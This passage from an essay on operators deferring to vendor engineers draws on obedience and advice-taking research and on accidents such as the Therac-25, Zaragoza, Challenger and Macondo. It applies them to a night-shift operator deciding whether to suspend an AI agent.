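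### Who answers for the harm

Milgram argued that people obey because they come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. He later called this the agentic state. One participant, whom Milgram gave the pseudonym Fred Prozi, protested repeatedly and asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said yes, and Prozi went on to 450 volts. Hofling's caller gave a similar assurance when he promised to sign the form.

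Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary nursing. They sent 500 registered nurses a questionnaire asking them to recall the most recent time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a doctor. The nurses who obeyed did not differ significantly from those who refused in their personal characteristics or in the circumstances of the incident. However, the nurses who refused held themselves more responsible for the potential harm, as Milgram's theory predicts.

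The survey asked about real orders, which is a considerable advantage over using an invented drug. But the nurses were explaining their own past behaviour, and those who had carried out a bad order had a motive to decide afterwards that the doctor was to blame. They may have felt less responsible before they obeyed, or only afterwards. Nurses may also remember refusing an order more readily than carrying one out without objecting, so the survey is a poor measure of how often they obey.

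Violato and colleagues describe displaced responsibility as one of the most consistently important influences on obedience, including in health care. They also cite research by Delaloye suggesting that deferring lets people concentrate on a single task when they have too much to think about. An operator could defer for both reasons. If the engineer says "I'll take responsibility for that," the operator has one less worry, and accepting the offer leaves more attention for the queue of reports.

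Half of the nurses who obeyed in Hofling's experiment gave a simpler explanation, which was that they thought the doctor knew best. They would presumably have thought so whoever signed the form. An operator may likewise trust an engineer's expertise even if the engineer hasn't offered to take the blame.

### How much weight people give to advice

A different line of experiments suggests that people listen to others too little. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate facts such as the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's estimate and let them revise their own. On the whole people moved towards the advice, but stayed closer to where they had started. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

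weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the gas company's operator thinks the agent is underrating 8 reports in every 100. The engineer says 2, and the operator settles on 6. The operator has moved 2 of the 6 points between the two original estimates, so the weight is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

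Whether that is too little depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent, unbiased and equally large on average, the best final estimate is the midpoint, 5, which means a weight of 0.5. The midpoint halves the average squared error of the operator's first guess. A weight of a third still cuts it by 44%, so giving too little weight to an equally accurate adviser loses little accuracy.

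Giving advice too little weight increases error more when the adviser is better. If the engineer's typical error is half the operator's, the ideal weight on the engineer's estimate is 0.8, and the operator should end up at 3.2. A weight of a third would make the average squared error more than twice as large as the ideal weight would. This calculation assumes that the engineer doesn't tend to guess low, but an engineer whose employer wants the system in use may do so.

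Gino (2008) found that people give more weight to advice they have paid for than to free advice of the same quality, and Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) linked an adviser's confidence to greater acceptance. People also tend to give more weight to experts' advice. A vendor engineer is expensive, usually sounds sure and knows the product, so an operator may discount the engineer's advice much less than participants in a quiz discounted advice from strangers. However, the deployer pays for the engineer, and nobody knows whether that cost influences an operator as it influenced Gino's participants.

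These results can be consistent with Hofling's, because advice can change a close decision even if the person discounts it heavily. An operator has to turn an estimate into a yes or a no. Suppose the operator would suspend the agent only if it were underrating more than 7 reports in 100. The operator's first estimate, 8, is above that limit and the revised one, 6, is below it, so the operator doesn't suspend the agent. The operator has done what the engineer wanted, despite giving the engineer's view only half as much weight as their own. With a limit of 5, the same operator would have suspended the agent.

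The experiments also have participants commit to their own estimate first. About half of the nurses who obeyed in Hofling's study had not noticed the dose limit, so they had nothing to weigh against the doctor's order. An operator who opens the four disputed reports before calling the engineer is in the same position as Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants, while one who calls first may have no independent estimate to defend.

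### A specialist against written guidelines

One experiment gave some doctors advice that contradicted written guidelines. In *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making*, Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues (2024) presented 475 general practitioners (GPs) in England with two invented cases. One patient was a 70-year-old who had trouble sleeping, and the other was a 27-year-old woman with no known lung disease who had been coughing for ten days. The GPs could prescribe sleeping tablets or antibiotics, or give no medication, which clinical guidelines supported in both cases. The researchers randomly assigned each GP to read the case with no advice, with advice to prescribe from a fellow GP, or with the same advice from a specialist.

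| Advice to prescribe | Prescribed sleeping tablets | Prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.4% |
| From a fellow GP | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| From a specialist | 73.8% | 24.0% |

The specialist's advice raised prescribing against the guidelines by 18 percentage points for sleeping tablets and 12 for antibiotics. Assuming it led no GP to withhold a drug they would otherwise have prescribed, the advice changed the decision of about two in five of the GPs who would have withheld sleeping tablets and about one in eight of those who would have withheld antibiotics. It had less effect on the antibiotics guideline, which more GPs followed without advice. An operator might likewise be more willing to drop a limit that colleagues already ignore, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

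These figures are useful because they include a comparison with no advice. An earlier survey in Spain, which Stoffel and colleagues discuss, found that about 78% of neurologists followed a colleague's recommendation that went against the guidelines for multiple sclerosis. The survey had no such comparison group, so some of those neurologists may have preferred that treatment anyway. Among the English GPs, 74% of those with a specialist's advice prescribed sleeping tablets, but more than half would have done so without it. A count of how often operators follow the engineer's recommendation would have the same problem, because some of them would have kept the agent running without calling the engineer.

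Contrary to the researchers' prediction, advice from a fellow GP did not significantly change antibiotic prescribing, and it made GPs less likely to prescribe sleeping tablets. The GPs did not simply follow the last colleague to advise them, and the adviser's standing mattered.

Experience did not clearly protect GPs from following advice that contradicted the guidelines. In the antibiotics case, 28.9% of GPs with more than ten years' practice prescribed after a specialist's advice, compared with 10.7% of those who received no advice. The difference was smaller among less experienced GPs and could have been due to chance. GPs also rated the antibiotics decision as harder when the advice contradicted the guidelines, but they did not report putting more effort into it. If operators react the same way, they may feel uneasy when an engineer contradicts the procedure but still not check anything.

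The cases were short descriptions in an online survey, with only two options and no patient waiting. GPs could not ring the specialist to ask why the advice departed from the guideline. In practice a call would often help, since a specialist with a good reason could explain it.

### Advice from someone who cannot give orders

A hospital doctor has formal authority over a nurse's work with patients. The nurses in Krackow and Blass's survey, whether they had obeyed or refused, saw doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority, meaning a right to give orders. Milgram's experimenter could not punish anyone, but he was in charge of the session and participants had agreed to take part on his terms. A vendor engineer has no such authority over the operator, because the operator works for the deployer.

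The high rates in the hospital experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often operators defer to engineers. Some of the obedience presumably came from fear of an angry superior, which should matter less when the adviser is a supplier. Some of that fear may remain if the deployer depends on the vendor, because a manager may be unhappy with an operator who keeps rejecting the engineer's advice, and the engineer may have more influence with that manager than the operator.

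Stoffel and colleagues' experiment is a better guide here, because a specialist can advise a GP but can't order the GP to write a prescription. Specialists still moved a substantial minority of GPs away from written guidelines. Expertise alone can therefore probably lead some operators to depart from a procedure, though how many would depend on the system, the procedure and the people. GPs are highly trained and make such decisions every day. An operator with three days' experience of a new model version knows much less, and so is less able to resist an engineer's advice or to recognise when it is right.

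The experiments by Hofling, Rank and Jacobson, Delaloye and Stoffel all used bad advice, so following it was always a mistake. A nurse who refused every telephone order would have had a perfect score in Hofling's experiment, and an operator who always ignored the engineer would do equally well in a similar one. On the gas company's night shift, however, that operator might suspend a working system because of harmless half-steps. To measure both following bad advice and ignoring good advice, an experiment would have to give operators correct advice on some alarms and wrong advice on others, and include a comparison group that received none.

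## Accident investigations: vendor advice followed and vendor advice overruled

Accident investigations involve engineers who believed their own advice and operators who were responsible for real aircraft or patients. The reports also cover cases in which a vendor's engineers urged caution and the customer overruled them.

### The F-35A lost at Eielson in January 2025

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A fighter took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, and its nose wheel would not retract. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen while the aircraft waited outdoors for 40 minutes at about −18°C, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*. When the pilot lowered the gear again, the nose wheel pointed about 25 degrees to the left. The pilot worked through the checklists, which included resetting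 the flight controls, but the wheel was still 17 degrees off and the checklists had no further steps.

The pilot then asked for a "Conference Hotel", the Air Force's name for a conference call with engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. This was the approved procedure for a problem like this. The base's supervisor of flying arranged the call, apparently in under 20 minutes, and passed messages between the pilot and the people on the call. Five Lockheed Martin engineers took part, three of them landing-gear specialists, along with a senior officer from the base. *Cold Comfort Conference Call*, an analysis by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes at length from the Air Force accident board's report, which describes the discussion.

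The group first considered an arrested landing, in which the aircraft's hook catches a cable across the runway. The pilot pointed out that the published procedure required all three wheels to be on the ground before the hook met the cable. With the crooked nose wheel on the ground, the aircraft might roll over or veer off the runway, so the group dropped the idea.

The next suggestion was a touch-and-go, landing on the main wheels only and taking off again at once. The group hoped this would cycle the sensors that detect weight on the wheels and let the nose wheel straighten. The supervisor told the pilot that the engineers thought success very unlikely. The pilot tried it at 12:18. The nose wheel did not move, but the aircraft now showed five new fault codes, including some for the main landing gear and its weight sensors. Ice had stopped the right main strut from extending fully after take-off,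 so the sensors on that side still registered weight. A camera on the wingman's aircraft filmed the strut, but the wingman did not notice it.

The people on the call disagree about how they discussed the five codes. One participant, apparently the supervisor, recalled that the engineers seemed much less concerned about the codes that did not involve the nose wheel. The senior officer recalled the engineers going through all five line by line. The engineers said they received only three codes, all for the nose gear. The call went through a personal phone, and nobody recorded it.

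The second touch-and-go, at 12:48, was faster and used all three wheels. The pilot had proposed it earlier, and the group on the call now agreed. It partly worked, because the nose wheel swung back to 6 degrees. But the left main strut then stuck as well. Every valid sensor reading now indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and the flight computer switched to the control settings for ground use. The aircraft became uncontrollable within seconds. The pilot ejected with minor injuries, and the Air Force lost the $196.5 million aircraft.

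The engineers had asked about fuel, the angle of the wheel and the fault codes, but not about where the aircraft was or how cold it was. Aerossurance finds it odd to criticize them for this, since they presumably knew that the supervisor was calling from Alaska in January. However, they may not have connected the cold with the fault. In April 2024 a Lockheed Martin maintenance newsletter had warned that the weight sensors failed more often in extreme cold, when aircraft left a heated hangar and took off 20 to 40 minutes later, and that ignoring such faults could make an aircraft hard to control. Nobody on the call used the newsletter, which shows that an operator can consult a vendor's engineers and still miss something the vendor knows.

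The newsletter only partly matched the Eielson accident, because it described sensors with internal damage and a danger on later flights, whereas the sensors at Eielson had not failed. The checklist also contributed to the accident, because it did not list every cause of the flight-control fault that appeared after the first touch-and-go. The pilot therefore reset the fault without learning that the main gear had caused it.

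The board's president found that decisions by the crew and the people on the call, along with poor control of the hydraulic fluid, contributed substantially to the loss. The board concluded that the aircraft could have landed safely, because another Eielson F-35A with watery fluid and a crooked nose wheel did so on 6 February. That flight came nine days after the call, so the conclusion relies on hindsight. The second aircraft's wheel was also only about 10 degrees off, and its pilot hadn't noticed the angle and so never had to weigh the risk. The board was a legal inquiry, and the Air Force does not publish its separate safety investigations.

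The Eielson accident is evidence that a formal, good-faith consultation can fail because the participants share an incomplete understanding of the situation. It is a poor example of deference, because the pilot questioned one idea and suggested another.

### Therac-25 and the maker's assurances

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files, which preserve much of AECL's advice in letters and sworn testimony.

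One operator testified that she had been told during training about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator's manual did not explain the numbered malfunction codes, and operators had no written rule for when such a fault meant they should stop. Faults were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most faults, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row.

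The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without the scanning that spreads it to a safe strength. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable. It redesigned that part of the system and told hospitals that the new version was at least 100,000 times safer. Yet in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration, AECL admitted that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". The improvement applied only if AECL had found the right cause, and Leveson and Turner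 think the cause was probably a software error.

Despite AECL's assurance, the foundation that ran Hamilton's clinic hired a consultant, who recommended a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. The clinic's lawyer asked AECL to fit one, but AECL did not do so at the time. Canada's radiation regulator wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, without letting the operator press a key to continue. AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three.

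At Yakima, Washington, staff saw striped reddening on a patient's hip after treatment in December 1985. They x-rayed the heating pad she slept with to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and wrote to AECL. AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later said they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude.

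The Tyler, Texas, case is the most instructive because the hospital commissioned an outside check. On 21 March 1986 its Therac-25 stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one the operator had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. The patient had received perhaps 100 times the intended dose, and he died five months later. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said that AECL staff also told him they knew of no other overexposures, although AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident months before.

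AECL's engineers suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent engineering firm investigated that theory thoroughly and found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. Even an independent check can miss the danger if, like this one, it tests only the vendor's explanation.

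After the second accident, Hager immediately took the machine out of use. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, found that the malfunction occurred when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL knew the software better than anyone in Tyler, but its engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that the edits had to be typed as fast as an experienced operator would type them.

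Hospitals might reasonably have accepted AECL's technical opinion, since they could not inspect the software. But the statement that no other patients had been hurt concerned AECL's own records, and hospitals relied on it because they had no simple way to check it. The gas company's operator would be in the same position if the engineer said that no other customer had reported trouble with Tuesday's version.

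### Zaragoza: a repaired machine and a needle that seemed stuck

On 5 December 1990 a radiotherapy accelerator at the Hospital Clínico in Zaragoza, Spain, stopped producing a beam. A technician from General Electric's subsidiary GE-CGR was servicing another machine next door, so the accelerator's operators asked him to look at it. He restored the beam two days later. From then on, the instrument on the control panel always showed an electron energy of 36 million electronvolts (MeV), even when staff selected 7, 10 or 13 MeV. The staff resumed treatment on 10 December and continued for ten days.

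The instrument's reading was correct. A short circuit was bending the electron beam too far, and the technician had compensated by raising the beam's energy to the maximum instead of finding the fault. He also left the machine in manual mode, which overrode the operators' choice of energy. *Informe sobre el accidente ocurrido en el acelerador lineal* (1991), from Spain's nuclear safety regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, explains this sequence. A later simulation suggested that patients meant to have 7 MeV treatment received about seven times the intended dose.

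The regulator's report says only that people assumed the needle was stuck. Teaching slides from IUPESM (2014), an international union of medical physicists and engineers, attribute that assumption to the operators. The report does not record the technician telling anyone that the needle was stuck or that the machine was safe. He may have said something reassuring, but the report contains no account from him. When the regulator met General Electric in March 1991, the company's lawyer declined to discuss the fault because it was part of a court case.

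The hospital's physics and radiation protection team said nobody had told them about the breakdown or the repair, so they did not check the beam before treatment resumed. The hospital's maintenance department first learned of the breakdown on 2 January. Under the service contract, the technician should have reported to a hospital foreman before starting and handed over a work note afterwards, but he did neither. The people who called him over had also bypassed the hospital's procedure for requesting repairs.

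The machine's manual rightly told staff to check that the selected energy matched the energy shown. In normal operation a mismatch blocks the beam, so the operators may have reasoned that a real mismatch would have stopped the machine. But the switch to manual mode had disabled that protection. The hospital had measured the dose rate every day until 1986, when it moved to monthly checks because the readings had been so stable. A daily measurement would probably have exposed the error on the first morning.

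On 20 December one of the operators mentioned the odd reading to the head of radiation protection, and the hospital suspended treatment. A measurement the next day confirmed the fault. An inspector from the regulator had also visited on the 20th. The hospital's representatives told him there were no problems, and he watched the machine treat a patient.

The machine treated 27 patients with electrons during those ten days. According to *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, an International Atomic Energy Agency training page, 15 of them died from the overexposure, and radiation was a major factor in two more deaths. Other counts differ. The Independent's *Victims of radiation overdose to sue* reports that 20 patients had died by the time of the trial, and that Spain's health institute accepted that the machine was responsible for at least 10 of those deaths. The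 11 defendants included the technician, the hospital's director, nurses and radiotherapists. The court sentenced the technician to six months in prison and ordered General Electric to compensate the families of 20 people, according to The Independent's *Cancer verdict*. *Leçons tirées de l’accident d’un accélérateur linéaire de l’hôpital de Saragosse* (2009) notes that the accident also considerably changed Spain's rules on protecting patients from radiation.

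The Zaragoza accident is weak evidence about spoken advice, because nobody has shown that the operators received any. They trusted a finished repair more than an instrument that contradicted it. After an engineer changes an AI system and leaves, its operators could likewise treat an unfamiliar dashboard reading as a display error.

### Lion Air and AirAsia

In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air wanted its pilots to train in a simulator before they flew Boeing's new 737 MAX, but Boeing persuaded it to drop the request. In messages that became public in January 2020, a Boeing pilot told the airline that simulator sessions were unnecessary because the MAX flew much like the previous model and regulators had accepted a short computer course. Boeing employees privately mocked the airline for asking.

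Boeing had a strong commercial reason to resist simulator training for the MAX. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. The MAX also had a new system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, and all 189 people on board died.

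Lion Air wanted to give its pilots simulator training that the rules did not require, and Boeing cited the rules to argue against it. Regulators had set the training requirement without full information about MCAS, so their approval was not an independent check on Boeing's opinion. Simulator training might not have saved Flight 610, because a session in 2017 would probably not have included an MCAS failure. In January 2020, after a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

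AirAsia Flight QZ8501 crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people. Three days earlier, the captain had seen a maintenance engineer, who did not work for a vendor, clear a recurring rudder fault on the ground by resetting circuit breakers. The captain asked whether pilots could do the same, and the engineer reportedly said they could whenever the cockpit display called for it. Indonesia's investigators concluded from the flight data that someone had apparently repeated the reset in flight, although the display had not called for it. The reset disconnected the autopilot, and the crew lost control.

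### Engineers who urged caution and were right to worry

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the very cold weather forecast for the launch would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch, when some gas had leaked past them.

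NASA's written launch criteria allowed air temperatures down to 31°F (−1°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the Thiokol engineers' evidence against launching, and one objected that they were trying to invent new launch criteria on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. *Challenger* lifted off at about 36°F, within the written limit, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew.

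The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. A vendor's commercial interest can therefore lead it to withdraw a warning as well as to offer false reassurance. Thiokol's head of engineering testified that the engineers normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but that night they felt they had to prove that it would fail. The gas company's suspension rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and an operator who asks the engineer to prove that the agent is dangerous gives up that protection.

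Before the *Challenger* launch, late verbal advice from vendor engineers contradicted an approved document, and the advice was right. Following the written temperature limit would not have prevented the loss of *Challenger*. An organisation that trains its staff to discount everything a vendor says outside the approved procedure would therefore also have launched.

The vendor engineer's warning at Macondo is harder to judge. Macondo was a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico that blew out on 20 April 2010. The engineer, Jesse Gagliano, worked for Halliburton, the cementing contractor, but had a desk in BP's Houston offices, much like a forward-deployed engineer. The crew planned to pump cement around the steel casing at the bottom of the well to seal out oil and gas. Devices called centralisers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that the cement surrounds it evenly.

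BP's original design called for 16 or more centralisers, but only six of the preferred type were available. On 15 April Gagliano told BP that his computer model showed more were needed, and further modelling suggested that 21 would be enough. A BP manager had 15 more flown to the rig. The leader of the well team objected that they were the wrong type and would take about ten hours to install, so BP used six. In a report on 18 April, Gagliano predicted a severe gas-flow problem if seven were used. The cement failed to seal the well, and the blowout killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig.

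BP had departed from both its own design and the contractor's advice, but its internal investigators concluded that the missing centralisers probably had not caused the disaster, because they believed the oil and gas had entered through the bottom of the casing. BP had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but simulations that Halliburton staff ran after the blowout also found little difference between six and 21 centralisers. Halliburton pleaded guilty in 2013 to destroying those simulations. A national commission on the spill also criticised Halliburton for going ahead although its own laboratory tests had suggested that the cement mixture was unstable. Gagliano's advice was sensible on the evidence he had, but nobody has shown that following it would have prevented the blowout.

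### Why accident reports are a biased sample

Dekker's objection to studies of rule-breaking before accidents applies equally to studies of bad advice. When a hospital follows a vendor engineer's advice and avoids an overdose, there is no accident to investigate, so advice that averts harm leaves few public records.

The number of accident reports can reveal little about how often vendor engineers give bad advice. Suppose that in each of two industries, vendor engineers advise operators to depart from the procedure 1,000 times, and the operators always agree. In the first industry, 100 pieces of advice are wrong and one in ten of those causes an accident. In the second, 500 are wrong and one in fifty of those causes an accident. Investigators in each industry write ten reports, all describing bad advice, although the engineers in the second industry are wrong five times as often. If good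 advice also prevented 50 accidents in the first industry, the reports would not show that either.

Cases of overruled caution have the same selection problem. Commissions examined the warnings about *Challenger* and Macondo because disasters followed. When a customer refuses a delay requested by a contractor's engineer and nothing goes wrong, the warning usually stays in private email. We therefore can't infer from these two cases how often such warnings are correct.

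Thiokol's engineers had a version of this problem. Much of the discussion before the launch was about flights with damaged O-rings, and damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature did not look decisive. The pattern became clear only when the commission later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder.

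Accident reports are more useful for showing how advice goes wrong. At Eielson, information about fault codes may have been lost as people passed it along. At Tyler, the outside check was based on the vendor's theory. Either could happen with an AI system, and a recorded line or a formal approval step would address some of these failures. The reports also show that always siding with the document, or always with the engineer, would sometimes have failed, since the manual was right at Zaragoza, for example, and the engineers were right about *Challenger*.

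| Case | Written instruction | Advice given | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A, Eielson | Checklists ended with the nose wheel still crooked | Two touch-and-goes, the second proposed by the pilot | Neither had the full picture; with hindsight, the board preferred a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection |
| Therac-25, Tyler | Manual did not explain the malfunction codes | AECL engineer: an overdose is impossible | The patients who reported burns, and later the hospital's physicist |
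| Zaragoza | Selected and displayed energies must match | None on record; the technician left the machine ready for use | The manual |
| Lion Air | Regulators accepted a computer course | Boeing: simulator training is unnecessary | Lion Air had reason to want more training, though it might not have prevented the crash |
| AirAsia QZ8501 | Reset breakers only when the cockpit display calls for it | Maintenance engineer reportedly gave the same condition | The instruction and the engineer; the crew apparently went beyond both |
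| *Challenger* | Launch allowed at 31°F or above | Thiokol engineers: wait for 53°F | The engineers |
| Macondo | BP's original design had 16 or more centralisers | Halliburton engineer: use more than six | The engineer had good grounds, but the effect on the blowout is disputed |

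## Field studies and surveys: vendor staff at the operator's side

Medical device representatives are the closest parallel to vendor engineers that researchers have studied for long. They work for companies that make implants and surgical equipment, and attend operations in which surgeons use their products. Like a vendor engineer, a representative often knows the product better than the person using it but has no authority over that person. Most operations end without an accident, so researchers who interview people about them also hear about advice that helped.

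### Device representatives in the operating theatre

For *Salespeople in the Surgical Suite*, O'Connor, Pollner and Fugh-Berman (2016) interviewed 19 people in the United States. Fourteen were surgeons in two focus groups. The others were the director of a surgical training programme, a medical assistant and three current or former representatives.

Vendor representatives make sure that the right equipment is in the operating theatre. A total knee replacement typically needs eight trays of instruments with 30 to 60 pieces in each, and one representative said he was the only person in the room who knew them all. Representatives may not touch anything during the operation, so they point a laser at the instrument that the surgeon needs next. Some surgeons want only this help, while others ask for step-by-step instructions. One surgeon broke a patient's thigh bone while fitting a hip replacement,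 which had never happened to him before. The representative had brought repair cables that the surgeon hadn't ordered, and talked him through using them at a point when he could hardly have stopped to read a manual.

A former representative said surgeons came to rely on this help after one company began offering to help them put the device in, where companies had previously just delivered it and left. That company outsold its rivals, so they copied it. An ear, nose and throat surgeon said that once a representative is always there, nobody makes the effort to learn the equipment properly, and the hospital may stop training its own staff. Another former representative knew of a hospital that had trained its staff and let no representatives into its theatres. Dependence on the vendor is therefore partly the deployer's choice, though it may be hard to reverse after a few years.

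The representatives were frank about money. One had earned 12.5% commission, about $600 for some one-hour operations. Another had repeated to surgeons his company's claim that a ceramic hip part should last longer in young patients, without knowing whether it was true. The part cost three times as much as the alternative. A salaried vendor engineer has a weaker financial motive, so the commercial pressure behind advice about AI systems may be lower than in these accounts.

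Nineteen volunteers recruited through colleagues can explain how a surgeon comes to depend on a representative, but they can't show how often a representative changes a surgeon's mind. Bedard, Moore and Shelton (2014), whose survey O’Connor and colleagues cite, received anonymous online answers from 43 industry representatives. Of these, 38 (88%) had given a surgical team verbal instruction during an operation, nine had touched a patient or a member of the team, and 16 had at some point felt too involved. The survey doesn't measure how often representatives give advice, because one who had instructed a surgeon once counts the same as one who does it every day.

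Sudarsky and colleagues (2013) studied doctors' actual stent use, rather than reports of it, over a year in one hospital's cardiac catheterisation laboratory. Doctors used more of a company's drug-coated stents when its representatives were present. The representatives may have influenced the doctors' decisions, but doctors may also have invited a representative when they already planned to use that company's stent.

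Physicians interviewed later in other countries described a similar dependence. For *We can't get along without each other*, Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 Canadian physicians who implant heart devices or artificial joints. Most said that representatives attended the majority of their operations, and one estimated 95% or more. The researchers had invited 561 physicians, so those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Purchasing rules can add to the dependence. *Multiple constraints compromise decision-making about implantable medical devices for individual patients* describes physicians who had to use devices chosen under purchasing agreements even though they did not feel entirely competent with them.

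The Canadian physicians mostly thought they could manage the conflict of interest themselves, by refusing money or checking claims with colleagues. Their hospitals gave them little help. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a 2006 British survey of the senior nurses of 79 gynaecology theatres, which found that 82% had no guidelines for visiting representatives.

Richards, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *Device reps in theatre*, found that Australia now has plenty of rules but hospitals apply them unevenly. They interviewed eight surgeons, seven representatives and nine nurses or other hospital staff. Company policy forbids representatives to direct treatment, yet one said they "softly nudge" surgeons by mentioning what another surgeon did in the same situation. A surgeon may not recognise such a remark as advice. A vendor engineer could influence an operator in the same way by mentioning that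 other customers left the agent running.

Some of the Australian representatives' interventions made surgery safer. One warned surgeons who were about to put a plate somewhere its maker had not intended, and told trainees to wait for the senior surgeon. But nurses said that representatives sometimes took over the final check that all the instruments were there, because they knew the trays best, and that the hospital's own staff then no longer checked independently.

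Customers can also press vendor staff to go beyond their role. Mueller and colleagues (2011) held focus groups with 17 American heart-device representatives, who said that clinicians asked them to decide how to program devices. They were reluctant to refuse for fear of losing sales. One Australian representative did refuse, and told the surgeon that the decision was the clinician's. A vendor engineer called at two in the morning may likewise say "it's safe to continue" mainly because the operator is asking for a yes or a no.

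### Surgical robots and hospitals' own rules

Hospitals decide how much supervised practice a surgeon needs before operating alone with a surgical robot, a process called credentialing. The vendor has a commercial reason to want hospitals to require less practice, since each extra supervised case delays the surgeon's regular use of the robot.

*Salesmen in the surgical suite* (Rabin, 2013), a New York Times report, quotes internal emails from Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot. In December 2009 a sales representative told a hospital in Billings, Montana, that its requirement of five supervised operations was "on the high side" and could have unintended consequences. The hospital replied that it would most likely reduce the number to three. In May 2011 a regional sales manager told staff not to let supervision or credentialing "get in our way". Intuitive's spokeswoman said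 the company makes no recommendations about who is qualified. Intuitive (2023) repeated that credentialing is up to hospitals and medical boards, and that its own training does not certify anyone.

The Billings exchange is direct evidence that a vendor's employee asked a customer to loosen a written safety rule and that the customer was willing. However, lawyers who were suing Intuitive supplied the emails and had a strong incentive to pick damaging ones. Nobody knows how many hospitals received such requests or how many refused.

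It is also unclear whether three supervised operations are much worse than five. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends a minimum of three to five, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, which covers both numbers. Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, reviewed the policies of about 42 American hospitals. Most required a course and a small number of supervised cases, which the reviewers thought was probably not enough. But the *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) notes that no data link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes, so neither the hospital nor the sales representative could have proved their case. When there is this little evidence, the outcome depends on which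 side has to prove its case, as it did on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* concerned an operation in September 2008, in which a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The surgeon had done two supervised operations, the minimum that Intuitive required, and this was his first without supervision. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and other serious complications, and died about four years later. In the state Supreme Court's opinion (2017), Justice Owens noted that the hospital had credentialed the surgeon after those two operations. Of two other hospitals in the state, one required three and the other four. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures.

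In its written advice, Intuitive recommended patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous surgery on the lower abdomen, but the surgeon operated on Taylor, whose index was 39 and who had had three such operations. According to Rabin, the surgeon said in a deposition that nobody had warned him against operating on a patient of that weight. He also testified that he had known Taylor was not an ideal candidate. The emails for which Rabin gives dates were all written after the operation, so they can't show that Intuitive pressed this hospital to relax its rules.

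A jury found that Intuitive had given the surgeon adequate warnings. In 2017 the Supreme Court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Owens reasoned that a hospital can't design a safe credentialing process without knowing the product's risks. An engineer who tells only the night-shift operator about Tuesday's new grading scale creates a similar problem, because the people responsible for the suspension rule don't know it needs changing.

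### What repair technicians know that manuals leave out

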